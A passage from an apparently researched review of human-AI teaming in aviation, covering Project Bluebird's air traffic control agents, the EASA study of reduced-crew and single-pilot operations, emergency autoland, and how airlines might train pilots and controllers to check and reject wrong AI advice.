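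The highlights made some mistakes easy to diagnose. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The speed difference was only 12 knots, which would close the gap by one mile every five minutes, so the controllers considered the slower aircraft irrelevant. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and the controllers could not see why.

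Falcon was harder to follow. The controllers liked seeing complete plans, but one said there was "a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises the routes of several aircraft together, and Carvell and colleagues found that its solutions look less like the techniques controllers learn. A supervisor would therefore have to judge an unfamiliar plan for the whole sector while the aircraft were already flying it.

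Neither agent uses machine learning, so strictly speaking neither would have a level under EASA's 2024 Concept Paper. The draft third issue covers symbolic AI, so it might apply to a rule-based agent like Hawk, but it is less clear whether it would apply to Falcon. This hardly matters to the supervisor, because a complex optimiser can be as hard to understand as a neural network. Human factors requirements for such systems should depend on whether people can predict and check their behaviour, whatever technique the developers used. The exam results are weak evidence of how more recent AI would perform, though other agents can take the same exam.

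Controllers did not always trust an agent they understood. They judged the agents by the standards of good controlling and often found them lacking. One described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early enough. Losing trust in this way is appropriate if the agent really is performing poorly. But a long run of good decisions could also lead supervisors to check less carefully.

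Controllers already adjust their trust in one another in a similar way. Procter and Rouncefield observed two UK operations rooms and found that controllers used more shortcuts with experienced colleagues they knew well. They were more cautious with newly qualified colleagues and made their intentions more explicit, though they could still rely on every colleague having passed the same training. An exam for agents could provide a similar starting point, but controllers would also need to learn an agent's particular weaknesses and relearn them whenever developers changed the software.

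A supervising controller must also remain able to control traffic manually. In the UK, controllers have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, which allows them to work a particular sector. If supervision counted towards those hours, a controller could keep the validation while rarely giving an instruction. If it didn't, the provider would have to schedule regular periods without the agent. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. A testable requirement could set minimum hours of manual control, including some in heavy traffic, when a supervisor would most need the skill.

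Bluebird's next major step is a "shadow" trial with live traffic. Karp and Iannotta describe NATS's plan to feed real-time flight data to an agent in 2026. The agent would direct only simulated aircraft, and the researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers handling the real ones. The data would flow one way, so the agent could not affect actual flights. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) calls the planned trial the first of its kind for a sector of airspace. As of early December 2026, NATS does not appear to have published results.

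A shadow trial can show how an agent handles uncertain winds and pilots who climb more slowly than expected, but not how well a person would supervise it, because the controllers in the operations room would be doing their normal work. To test supervision, the project would need a separate simulation in which controllers spend a full shift supervising an agent that occasionally makes a plausible mistake.

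### What designers want from the guidance

The people who build these systems often need more specific advice than researchers can give. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they held for 20 people working on JARVIS, a SESAR project developing AI assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. They sorted the participants' 103 comments into 13 topics and compared them with a 2022 report on human-AI teaming by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

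Human-centred design was the most common topic, with 15 mentions, followed by trust with 11 and interaction with 10. Participants mainly wanted to know how to present information without overwhelming the user. Situation awareness and task sharing, which are central to EASA's objectives, received only four mentions each.

| What the designers wanted to know | What the National Academies report offers |
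|---|---|
| How far should an assistant adapt its behaviour during operations? | It states that no clear guidelines exist yet. |
| How should people train to work with AI? | It finds much research on training human teams and very little on human-AI teams. |
| What data about users may a system record and keep? | It mentions the issue occasionally. |
| What should happen when the AI is wrong or stops working? | It concentrates on detecting bias and making AI aware of its limits. |
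| What does the user need to know to do the task? | It gives advice that designers can apply. |

EASA's objectives fill part of the gap on failures but are less helpful on training.

One participant raised the concern that a system trained on past traffic data that favoured one airline might keep putting that airline's flights first. This could affect a runway assistant like ISA. A controller who checked each sequence for safety would probably not notice, because each decision could look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare delays between airlines over weeks or months, so this check should be the responsibility of the organisation that runs the system, not the controller on duty.

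Many participants doubted that they were building teammates. They described their current systems as clever tools that deliver information, and one asked whether aviation wanted an AI teammate or a smart system. Their view is close to the FAA's, although the project was European. It also suggests that guidance on negotiation and shared goals may be of little use to designers until they have solved more basic problems with displays and failures.

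The workshop lasted only 25 minutes, and the participants included managers and communications specialists as well as engineers. The organisers gave a badge to the group that listed the most challenges, so the number of mentions is a weak guide to how much each topic matters. Still, a designer would have to answer the questions before completing a prototype.

### What has reached live operations

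The AI tools in live operation have much less authority than Bluebird's agents. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system automated controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts, but leave the controller to resolve them. The closest system they knew of was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype not yet in operation, which uses hand-written methods instead of recent AI techniques.

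Bluebird's simulation technology has been put to practical use, but its agents have not yet. NATS (2026) announced in January that it had used BLADE, a platform that grew out of the project, to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. Recruitment is a sensible place to start because a fault in the simulation can't endanger an aircraft, although it could make an applicant's assessment unfair.

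In a trial called Operation Blue Skies, AI models predict where persistent condensation trails, or contrails, will form, so that selected flights can avoid those areas with small changes of altitude. Contrails can trap heat, and according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*, about 5% of the warming they cause worldwide comes from Shanwick, a block of airspace over the North Atlantic. Tests are planned for 20 to 40 days in each of the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28.

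International Airport Review reports that controllers will manage the flights using existing procedures and communication channels, at times when traffic is light. Although they cannot check whether a contrail would have formed, they can check whether another aircraft is at the new altitude, as they would for any other change. If the AI's prediction is wrong, the flight may burn some extra fuel for no benefit, but the controller still decides how to keep aircraft apart.

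## One pilot and an automated system: the European study of reduced crews

COMBI and ISA advise flight crews and tower controllers without reducing staffing. Aircraft manufacturers have also asked EASA to consider automation that would allow smaller crews, and EASA has studied two proposals. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airliner would take off and land with two pilots, but one would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. Many long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and eMCO would let airlines operate some of these flights with only two pilots. Under single-pilot operations, an airliner would have one pilot from take-off to landing.

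Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO, according to Travel Tomorrow. The idea extends the "controlled rest" that pilots already take. EASA's guidance allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO rest period would last 120 to 150 minutes.

EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then went through the events a crew might face in flight, from a routine radio call to a fire in the cockpit, and asked what would change with only one pilot at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment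 for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

### What the second pilot does

The table sets out the second pilot's main functions. The right-hand column takes a human colleague as the standard, as the researchers did.

| Function | What a machine could supply | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is incapacitated | Cameras, eye trackers and checks on control inputs, which detect some forms | Detect full and partial incapacitation as fast as a colleague, in about 90 seconds on average |
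| Taking over | An autopilot that holds a cruising aircraft steady | Keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot is fit to fly, or land it if there is no second pilot |
| Cross-checking and catching errors | Automatic checks of predictable actions | Protect against slips and wrong decisions at least as well as a colleague |
| Sharing the workload | Guided checklists, text messages from controllers, automatic calculations | Keep the work manageable for one pilot during a serious failure |
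| Giving a second opinion | A diversion assistant | Bring in relevant facts that the pilot has missed |

The 90-second target comes from a 1971 simulation in which colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation. The target is modest, but the researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A colleague notices sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd control input, and can then ask the pilot a question. Sunglasses and changing light may defeat an eye tracker. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in the cruise, when a pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A system could ask the pilot to respond at intervals, like the dead-man's device in a train, but designers would have to keep it from raising false alarms or interrupting other work.

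Cabin crew could instead check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay before anyone found out would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

Sudden medical incapacitation is rare, but a second pilot makes a great difference when it happens. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 cases. The aircraft and operations differed, so crew size may not explain the whole gap in outcomes.

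Milder problems are much more common. Pilots who answered the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the researchers assume the answers include severe tiredness.

### Flying alone while the captain rests

For *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit as if to rest, leaving the other pilot to fly alone. When that pilot pressed a call button, the captain came back within about three minutes. The captain was supposed to only watch and catch up for the first 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that impairs thinking after waking. Each crew flew two scenarios. The pilots rated their workload and situation awareness,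 and the researchers studied video recordings.

In the first scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critical. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. No rule specified when to call the captain. Four pilots called early, and five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less to do, because they could share the decision. One who waited set course for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised his mistake only when he explained the plan to the captain. In another crew, the returning captain missed the closure notice and was the first to choose Lisbon.

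In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated on the way from Munich to San Francisco, and another failed as the captain sat down. The procedure required pilots to call the captain at the first caution, and all nine did. Their median rating for mental demand while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, and two pilots gave the maximum. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several pilots said that the A350's automation had made the failures manageable and that an older aircraft would have been much harder to fly alone.

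In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without the captain. The crew later changed four of those choices. The first choice was not always an error, since a captain may weigh runway length against flying time differently. But half is a high proportion for decisions that would have stood if the captain had not returned.

The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, by calculating landing distances or joining in the decision. Many found it artificial to sit and watch, particularly as they were responsible for the flight. They had not really slept, so they had less reason to wait than a groggy captain would. But people who have just woken tend to overestimate how fit they are, so letting captains decide when they are ready would not be a safe alternative to the rule.

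The returning captains also rated their situation awareness higher than the pilots who had been flying throughout did, with a median of 49.6 against 39.0 in the medical scenario. This is weak evidence that they had caught up, because people can't report gaps in their awareness that they haven't noticed. A SAGAT question such as "Which airports are open?" would have been a better test.

### Waking up to an engine fire

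*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that used real sleep. Five crews reported to an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours of sleep. From 6.30, the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing facial electrodes to record sleep, while the captain flew. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

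Crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the button that isolates the burning engine after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other crews. However, one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, and his captain carried out both pilots' parts of the procedure. Five crews are too few for statistical tests. The woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been in light sleep, and earlier research suggests that sleep inertia affects accuracy more than speed. An engine fire also has a well-rehearsed checklist, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a newly woken pilot would handle an unfamiliar problem.

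The pilot who stays awake may be a greater concern than the one resting. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. Flying alone may not have been the cause, because the captains couldn't have coffee or snacks as they would on a real flight, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake. One captain said he had deliberately slowed down after the airport closed, to give his colleague time to wake up. A rule meant to protect the resting pilot could therefore delay the response to an emergency.

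Two hazards have no obvious procedural solution. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

### The conclusion and the replies

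Rutten and colleagues based their conclusion on five problems: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and toilet breaks. They could not measure how much riskier eMCO would be, because the manufacturers did not disclose how their new systems would work. In 2022 Airbus had set out aims that included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, helping the pilot with failures and allowing a safe toilet break, but it gave no details of how it would achieve them. A better cockpit might therefore be safe enough for eMCO even though the present one is not. But the manufacturers have to prove that their design is safe, and only they have the information to do so.

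Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that pilot associations called the result a "clear validation" of their concerns but "not a final verdict". The European Cockpit Association had already opposed both proposals, arguing that eMCO was meant to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours by giving them more rest in flight. The researchers saw no sign that the EU would relax those limits, and expected little economic benefit unless it did.

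This dispute also bears on safety. If a flight can stay within the limits only because each pilot has slept, waking a colleague early might mean landing before the destination. Pilots in the A350 experiment raised this concern, and first officers added that they would hesitate to wake a captain without a very good reason. Both concerns encourage a pilot to delay waking a colleague, and the medical scenario showed what can go wrong during such a delay.

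EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 before the study ended, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that EASA paused the work after the final report. EASA now plans to focus on "smart cockpit" technology, which would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits with two pilots on board. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) adds a rulemaking task on alerting systems for the crews of large aeroplanes.

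Starting with two pilots is sensible because airlines could compare what a drowsiness monitor detects with what a colleague notices, and the colleague would be there if the monitor failed. But data from two-pilot flights would not show how bored a lone pilot becomes or how much they come to depend on the monitor.

### Requirements for a pilot alone

The researchers drew up a list of protections from the experiments and from what the pilots told them afterwards. The main ones for eMCO are:

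- Before one pilot leaves, the crew agree on diversion airports, review the weather there and settle what would end the rest period.
- The criteria for calling the resting pilot are as clear as possible.
- The autopilot keeps working after serious system failures.
- The aircraft checks irreversible actions before they take effect.
- Information about a failure goes automatically to the tablet that calculates landing distances.
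- Displays summarise what happened during the rest period, so that the returning pilot can catch up.
- Once both pilots are back on duty, they go through any major decision again, using a method such as FOR-DEC.
- Pilots practise interrupted rest periods in regular training.

Most of these still need a threshold. The one on displays could read, "Five minutes after sitting down, the returning pilot can name every failed system and every closed airport on the diversion list." The five-minute limit is only an example, but an evaluator could test whether a pilot meets it. At least one captain in the Munich simulator might not have met it.

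Several pilots also asked for a system that recommends diversion airports, as a second opinion. A tool that read closure notices would have caught the Lisbon error, but it would not have helped in Zhang's Hamburg scenario because the AI there had no traffic data. A colleague can contribute knowledge that no database contains, so a manufacturer that offers an assistant as a substitute for one should have to test it on problems outside its data.

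The central rule for single-pilot airliners would be CS 25.1523, which requires a manufacturer to show that the minimum crew is sufficient for safe operation. Workload under this rule includes controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. EU operating rules would also have to change. Evidence on workload alone would not show that the pilot's mistakes would be caught, because a pilot with a comfortable workload can still mishear an altitude.

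Rutten and colleagues considered replacing the second pilot with a trained member of the cabin crew, an operator on the ground, or automation. The cabin crew member could step in, but would need regular practice and would have to be on every flight. A ground operator could supervise several aircraft and help when one had a problem. That would require a secure and reliable data link, and the operator might face long periods of boredom followed by sudden heavy work. Assigning one ground operator to each aircraft would avoid divided attention but save no staff.

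Some small jets, such as the HondaJet, already fly with one pilot. Their approval depends on conditions that operators have to follow, such as having a working autopilot. Regulators also accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew its single-pilot authorisation for certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

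### Emergency autoland

Automation can already replace the pilot completely in some small aircraft, but only in an emergency. The best-known example is Garmin's Autoland. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also engage by itself, such as when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, runway length, weather and fuel, then flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. On the way, an automated voice tells controllers by radio about the emergency and the intended landing, while the cockpit screens show passengers in simple terms what is happening. A pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot. The system follows fixed rules and does not learn.

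Its first reported use in a real emergency was in December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air that landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Two pilots were on board, and neither was incapacitated. According to the operator, the cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. The operator said they left it engaged and monitored it because they were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. This account does not come from an official investigation.

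The pilots' choice was a reasonable way to reduce their workload, but the system was not designed as a teammate. It could only fly the whole approach or hand everything back. Its radio message also reported that the pilot was incapacitated, which misled controllers about who was on board and able to act. A system for normal airline use would need to distinguish "the pilot cannot respond" from "the automation is flying", and let a conscious pilot correct the message.

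The standard of proof would differ too. In a small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed, the alternative to an automatic landing is probably a crash, so even an imperfect system is worth having. On a single-pilot airliner, the same function would replace a second pilot who can take over on every flight. Rutten and colleagues conclude that during take-off and landing, the aircraft must detect incapacitation almost instantly and be able to continue or abandon the manoeuvre by itself. An aircraft that could do all this would be nearly autonomous. Its pilot would mostly monitor it and make the decisions that nobody had foreseen, possibly after hours with nothing to do.

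## Turkish Airlines and the training of crews to work with AI

If there were fewer pilots in the cockpit, each would have to be better at catching the automation's mistakes. Airlines are only starting to work out how to teach this. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) describes how Turkish Airlines has approached it. Sarikaya and Altunok work at the airline's flight training centre, so the paper is partly the airline's account of itself.

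### What Turkish Airlines introduced

The AI tools in the case study are for staff on the ground:

- Dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress, get suggestions for fuel-efficient routes.
- Crew planners work with algorithms that draft rosters within the legal limits and take fatigue into account.
- Maintenance staff receive forecasts of when parts will wear out, based on aircraft sensor data.
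- Safety analysts use software that looks for early signs of trouble in operational data.

The study's abstract is largely about pilots, but the study describes no AI assistant in the cockpit. It calls the AI tools "collaborative cognitive partners", though they make forecasts and recommendations and leave the decisions to people. EASA would probably classify them as Level 1A or 1B, below the level it called human-AI teaming in 2024.

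Pilots still depend on these tools indirectly. A captain may follow a flight plan and a roster that AI helped to prepare. If the dispatch tool underestimates the fuel needed for a congested airport, the captain is the last person who can ask for more. Captains are more likely to do so if the plan shows which figures came from the AI.

Staff told the researchers that the tools made work more efficient but also harder, because they had to interpret and check the outputs and deal with uncertainty. A dispatcher who once confirmed that a plan followed procedure now has to judge whether the software has balanced competing constraints sensibly. Staff from different cultural backgrounds could also interpret the same output differently. Sarikaya and colleagues suggest that people used to strong hierarchies may treat a recommendation as the company's wish and accept it, while people sceptical of automation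 may dismiss good advice. Some interviews suggested that unclear accountability discouraged staff from challenging the AI.

These findings are plausible, but the study gives readers little to check them with. It doesn't state how many people the researchers interviewed or what they asked. The text mentions interviews, internal policies and training materials, but the summary of methods lists only literature, regulatory documents and operational reports. The study includes no measurements from before and after the tools arrived.

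It is also unclear how much of the training exists. The study reports that scenarios with ambiguous, conflicting or degraded AI outputs have "emerged as a critical pedagogical mechanism", but it gives no syllabus, number of sessions or results. The "Turkish Airlines Human–AI Teaming Implementation Model" is a proposal based on the airline's experience. It would keep AI in an advisory role, favour outputs that staff can interpret, and add AI skills to existing training. Another airline could use it as a list of things to consider, but not as evidence that the training works.

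### Where AI skills fit in existing training

Sarikaya and colleagues want to add these skills to competency-based training and assessment, which ICAO promotes and EASA has written into its rules. Competency-based training starts from what a person must be able to do on the job, breaks that down into behaviours an instructor can observe, and assesses the trainee against them. Older programmes counted hours and tested set manoeuvres. Evidence-based training applies the competency-based approach to airline pilots' regular simulator sessions, with scenarios chosen from data on accidents, incidents and everyday flights.

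EASA's framework for airline pilots has nine competencies: knowledge, procedures, communication, flying with automation, flying by hand, leadership and teamwork, problem-solving and decision-making, situation awareness, and workload management. ICAO's framework for controllers overlaps with it and adds skills such as keeping aircraft apart and coordinating with other sectors. Both frameworks can be kept for work with AI, but they lack an agreed set of behaviours that show whether someone works well with an AI assistant.

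The case study proposes four criteria, including "critical evaluation of algorithmic recommendations" for decision-making. Instructors can't grade that consistently, because one might accept a doubtful look while another might expect a full recalculation. The right-hand column below gives more specific versions, written for a diversion assistant like COMBI.

| What AI adds | Existing competency | Behaviour an instructor could observe |
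|---|---|---|
| Knowing the assistant's limits and data sources | Knowledge | Before the flight, the pilot names the main factors the assistant ignores, such as traffic at the alternate airport |
| Recognising its failure modes | Situation awareness | The pilot notices that a recommendation uses an old weather report |
| Deciding when to reject advice | Problem-solving and decision-making | The pilot checks the advice against another source and gives a reason for accepting or rejecting it |
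| Leading a team that includes a machine | Leadership and teamwork | After each change, the captain states which tasks the assistant has and which each pilot has |

Controllers also need to know the limits and data sources of AI tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK controllers, trainees and instructors at work, concludes that controllers will need training in how AI tools behave, including their strengths and weaknesses. It considers informal knowledge-sharing among controllers just as important as formal training. For instance, a controller might learn from a colleague that the sequencing tool underestimates how long one airline's crews take to leave the runway. Providers could collect such observations and pass them to instructors, who could share them with controllers on other shifts.

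General knowledge of AI is a weaker substitute for knowledge of the particular assistant a pilot uses. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez notes that the EU AI Act requires staff to have a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and he suggests that flight schools start with a training programme on AI. Such a course could explain what training data are and why a model's output can sound certain but be wrong, but a pilot also has to know what the assistant does with an out-of-date weather report.

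*Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, the companion paper by Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), focuses on pilot confusion. With conventional automation, pilots mostly get confused about which mode the system is in. With AI, they may also be unsure why it recommends something and whether it is still pursuing the crew's goal. This kind of confusion can build up slowly, without the surprise of an unexpected mode change, until little safety margin is left.

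Ziakkas and colleagues propose that instructors assess how crews handle confusion instead of treating it as a personal failing. A good crew would notice that something doesn't make sense, say so, keep the workload under control and act to restore a shared understanding of the situation. This is useful because instructors can see or hear each of those steps. However, they argue for this training approach without reporting a trial of it.

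It also describes operational AI as learning and changing over time. Trainers should be careful with that description, because EASA's proposals rule out continuous learning in certified systems.

ICAO's framework already expects pilots to validate information and check it for gross errors, but plausible wrong advice is difficult because it contains no gross error. Procter and colleagues describe a more useful routine that controllers followed in Project Bluebird's sessions. The controllers first checked whether the agent had identified the right aircraft as relevant, and then whether its plan suited those aircraft. A pilot could do the same with a diversion assistant by checking its inputs before its answer. An agent that starts from the wrong traffic or weather can still reach a reasonable-looking conclusion, and someone who checks only the conclusion will probably miss the problem.

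In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan expects leaders of human-AI teams to need specialised training once AI carries out tasks itself. A captain would, for example, have to make sure the first officer still speaks up after the AI assistant makes a recommendation.

Sarikaya and colleagues note that regulators have not harmonised definitions of such behaviours, so each airline has to show that its own training is adequate. Two airlines could therefore both report that their pilots are competent with AI but mean different things, and pilots who moved between them would have to start their training again.

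### How people get to know an AI teammate

An airline could give its pilots a manual, let them practise with an AI assistant, or do both. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology that compared a written description with practice.

Sixty participants played a simplified surveillance game. Each flew one aircraft while an AI agent flew another, and together they had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range and risking damage. The agent's aircraft was tougher than the participant's, so it made sense to give the agent more of the dangerous work. Participants could let the agent choose its own priorities, set its priorities themselves, or direct it to a specific point.

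The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document on how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. A second group flew a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only what the agent was for and how to command it. Everyone played four rounds, then took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in given situations.

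| Group | Average score per round | Correct quiz answers out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice with the agent | 1,295 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 1.50 |

The differences in this table are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.37 for the quiz). SAGAT scores for situation awareness were also similar across the groups.

Preparation did change how people used the agent. Both prepared groups sent it to identify weapons more often than the control group did, particularly in the first two rounds. The control group worked out the same strategy later. This is a reason for airlines to prepare crews beforehand, since unprepared crews would have to learn an assistant's strengths and weaknesses on passenger flights.

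Each method had drawbacks. Participants who had read the document tended to give the agent all the risky work and stick to that plan, which produced steady scores but few very high ones. Eight of them needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, but they understood less about how it worked and reported more effort and frustration.

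The quiz also showed that a written rule can be of little help. The agent prioritized a quarter of the map only if it contained at least seven more unknown targets than any other quarter. Only 45% of the document group correctly answered what the agent would do if the difference were six. Most participants found the agent's formulas too complex to use during the game. They valued knowing how it chose its next target and what it was better at than they were.

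Experience with AI in general didn't help either. In the two prepared groups, participants with such experience averaged 1.45 correct answers, while those without it averaged 2.11. The numbers are too small to conclude that the experience is harmful, but Bowers and colleagues suspect that it led people to assume the agent worked like systems they already knew. Participants without it also had misconceptions, such as that all machine learning systems keep learning while in use.

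Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, although they didn't test the combination. The experiment can't show in detail how to prepare airline crews, because the participants were university students and staff who played video games, the agent followed fixed rules, and nobody measured whether participants could catch its mistakes. The 737 MAX manuals left out MCAS altogether, but the experiment suggests that even a good description of a system may not be enough until pilots have used it.

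### Practising with wrong advice

Kirwan could not assess many of the training requirements because HAIKU's three main prototypes were at too early a stage, but pilots and controllers who took part in the trials said they would want specialised training. Kirwan argues that crews need realistic simulations in which they see an assistant fail or become unavailable, as well as work.

Research on nurses supports him. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients were heading for an emergency. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, participants easily judged some cases correctly without AI, but consistently got them wrong when the AI's prediction was misleading. If pilots react similarly, skill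 at choosing a diversion airport unaided won't fully protect them from a bad recommendation. The Ohio State researchers want to test people when the AI's performance is good, mediocre and poor, and a training programme could do the same.

The following session shows how this might work. All the figures are invented. A two-pilot crew has a hydraulic fault that weakens the brakes, and has to divert. The assistant recommends airport A, which has a 2,200-metre runway. It calculates that the aircraft needs 1,700 metres to land and stop on a dry runway, and adds a 15% safety margin:

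1,700 × 1.15 = 1,955 metres

That leaves 245 metres to spare. The assistant shows high confidence, because it knows this fault well and its training data included many dry runways. But it has used the 13:20 weather report, and a report from 13:50 gives heavy rain. On the wet runway, the aircraft needs 2,100 metres before the margin:

2,100 × 1.15 = 2,415 metres

The runway is now 215 metres too short. Airport B is ten minutes further away and has a dry 3,000-metre runway. The crew have enough fuel to reach it if they decide within eight minutes.

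The trainees have two ways to notice the problem. The assistant displays the time of its weather report beside the landing distance, and the newer report is on the crew's ordinary weather page. Instructors must make sure that such evidence is available, or the session will only measure luck. They then award two points, one or none for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Two points | One point |
|---|---|---|
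| Checks the inputs | Compares the report with the latest weather within three minutes | Does so only after the instructor, as controller, mentions rain |
| States the problem | Says that the landing distance assumes a dry runway | Expresses doubt about A without giving a reason |
| Checks the answer | Recalculates the distance for a wet runway | Estimates that A is too short without calculating |
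| Decides in time | Chooses B within eight minutes | Chooses B in time, but only after turning towards A |
| Keeps control of the flight | One pilot monitors the flight path throughout | Monitoring lapses briefly, and the crew correct it |

A crew that chooses airport B because the captain has landed there before would be safe, but could score only four points, two for deciding in time and two for monitoring the flight. Choosing by familiarity would not protect them the next time the familiar airport was the wrong choice. An airline should therefore require crews to earn points for checking the inputs, as well as a minimum total.

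A trainee could also do well in this session by distrusting everything the assistant recommends. To prevent that, other sessions have to include good advice. Suppose a pilot receives eight recommendations over a year of training, two of them wrong. The airline can subtract the share of good advice the pilot rejects from the share of bad advice the pilot rejects:

- A pilot who rejects everything scores 100% − 100% = 0.
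- A pilot who accepts everything scores 0% − 0% = 0.
- A pilot who rejects both pieces of bad advice and one of the six good ones scores 100% − 17% = 83%.

Two errors are too few to grade an individual this way, because a pilot who catches only half of all errors would still catch both a quarter of the time. The measure is more useful for a whole fleet, where an airline can see whether pilots catch more errors after training and which kinds they keep missing.

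Ziakkas and colleagues favour scenarios in which the AI's behaviour is ambiguous and there is no clear right answer. These would suit a debriefing, where crews can compare their reasoning, but they make poor tests. The wet runway scenario has a definite answer, so it can be used for both discussion and testing. In the debriefing, the instructor should ask the crew what they checked before telling them about the error, because people who know the answer tend to remember having suspected it.

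The timing could come from the simulator's recordings. African Pilot (2026) reports that the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA would let algorithms inform an assessment but leave the assessment itself to trained pilots. That is reasonable here, because software could easily record when the crew opened the weather page but might not detect whether they understood what they read.

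Pilots should know that some sessions contain wrong advice, though not which ones. They should also know that the assistant is wrong more often in training than in service. Otherwise they could come to think it is less reliable than it is, and might ignore it when it is right.

### Keeping the skills the assistant replaces

A pilot can reject advice and do the task unaided only if they still know how to do it. Sarikaya and Ziakkas both list the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI, but neither paper measures it. The best evidence comes from research on conventional automation.

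In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they reported practising these skills rarely. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

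Hand-flying can deteriorate too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible because a pilot can keep the basic skill and still lose accuracy.

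The first study raises more concern about AI assistants, because tools like COMBI take over part of the comparing and judging, which is closer to the skills that had weakened than to those that had lasted. Extra hand-flying would not preserve pilots' ability to compare and judge. They would need to practise choosing a diversion airport from basic weather and fuel data with the assistant switched off.

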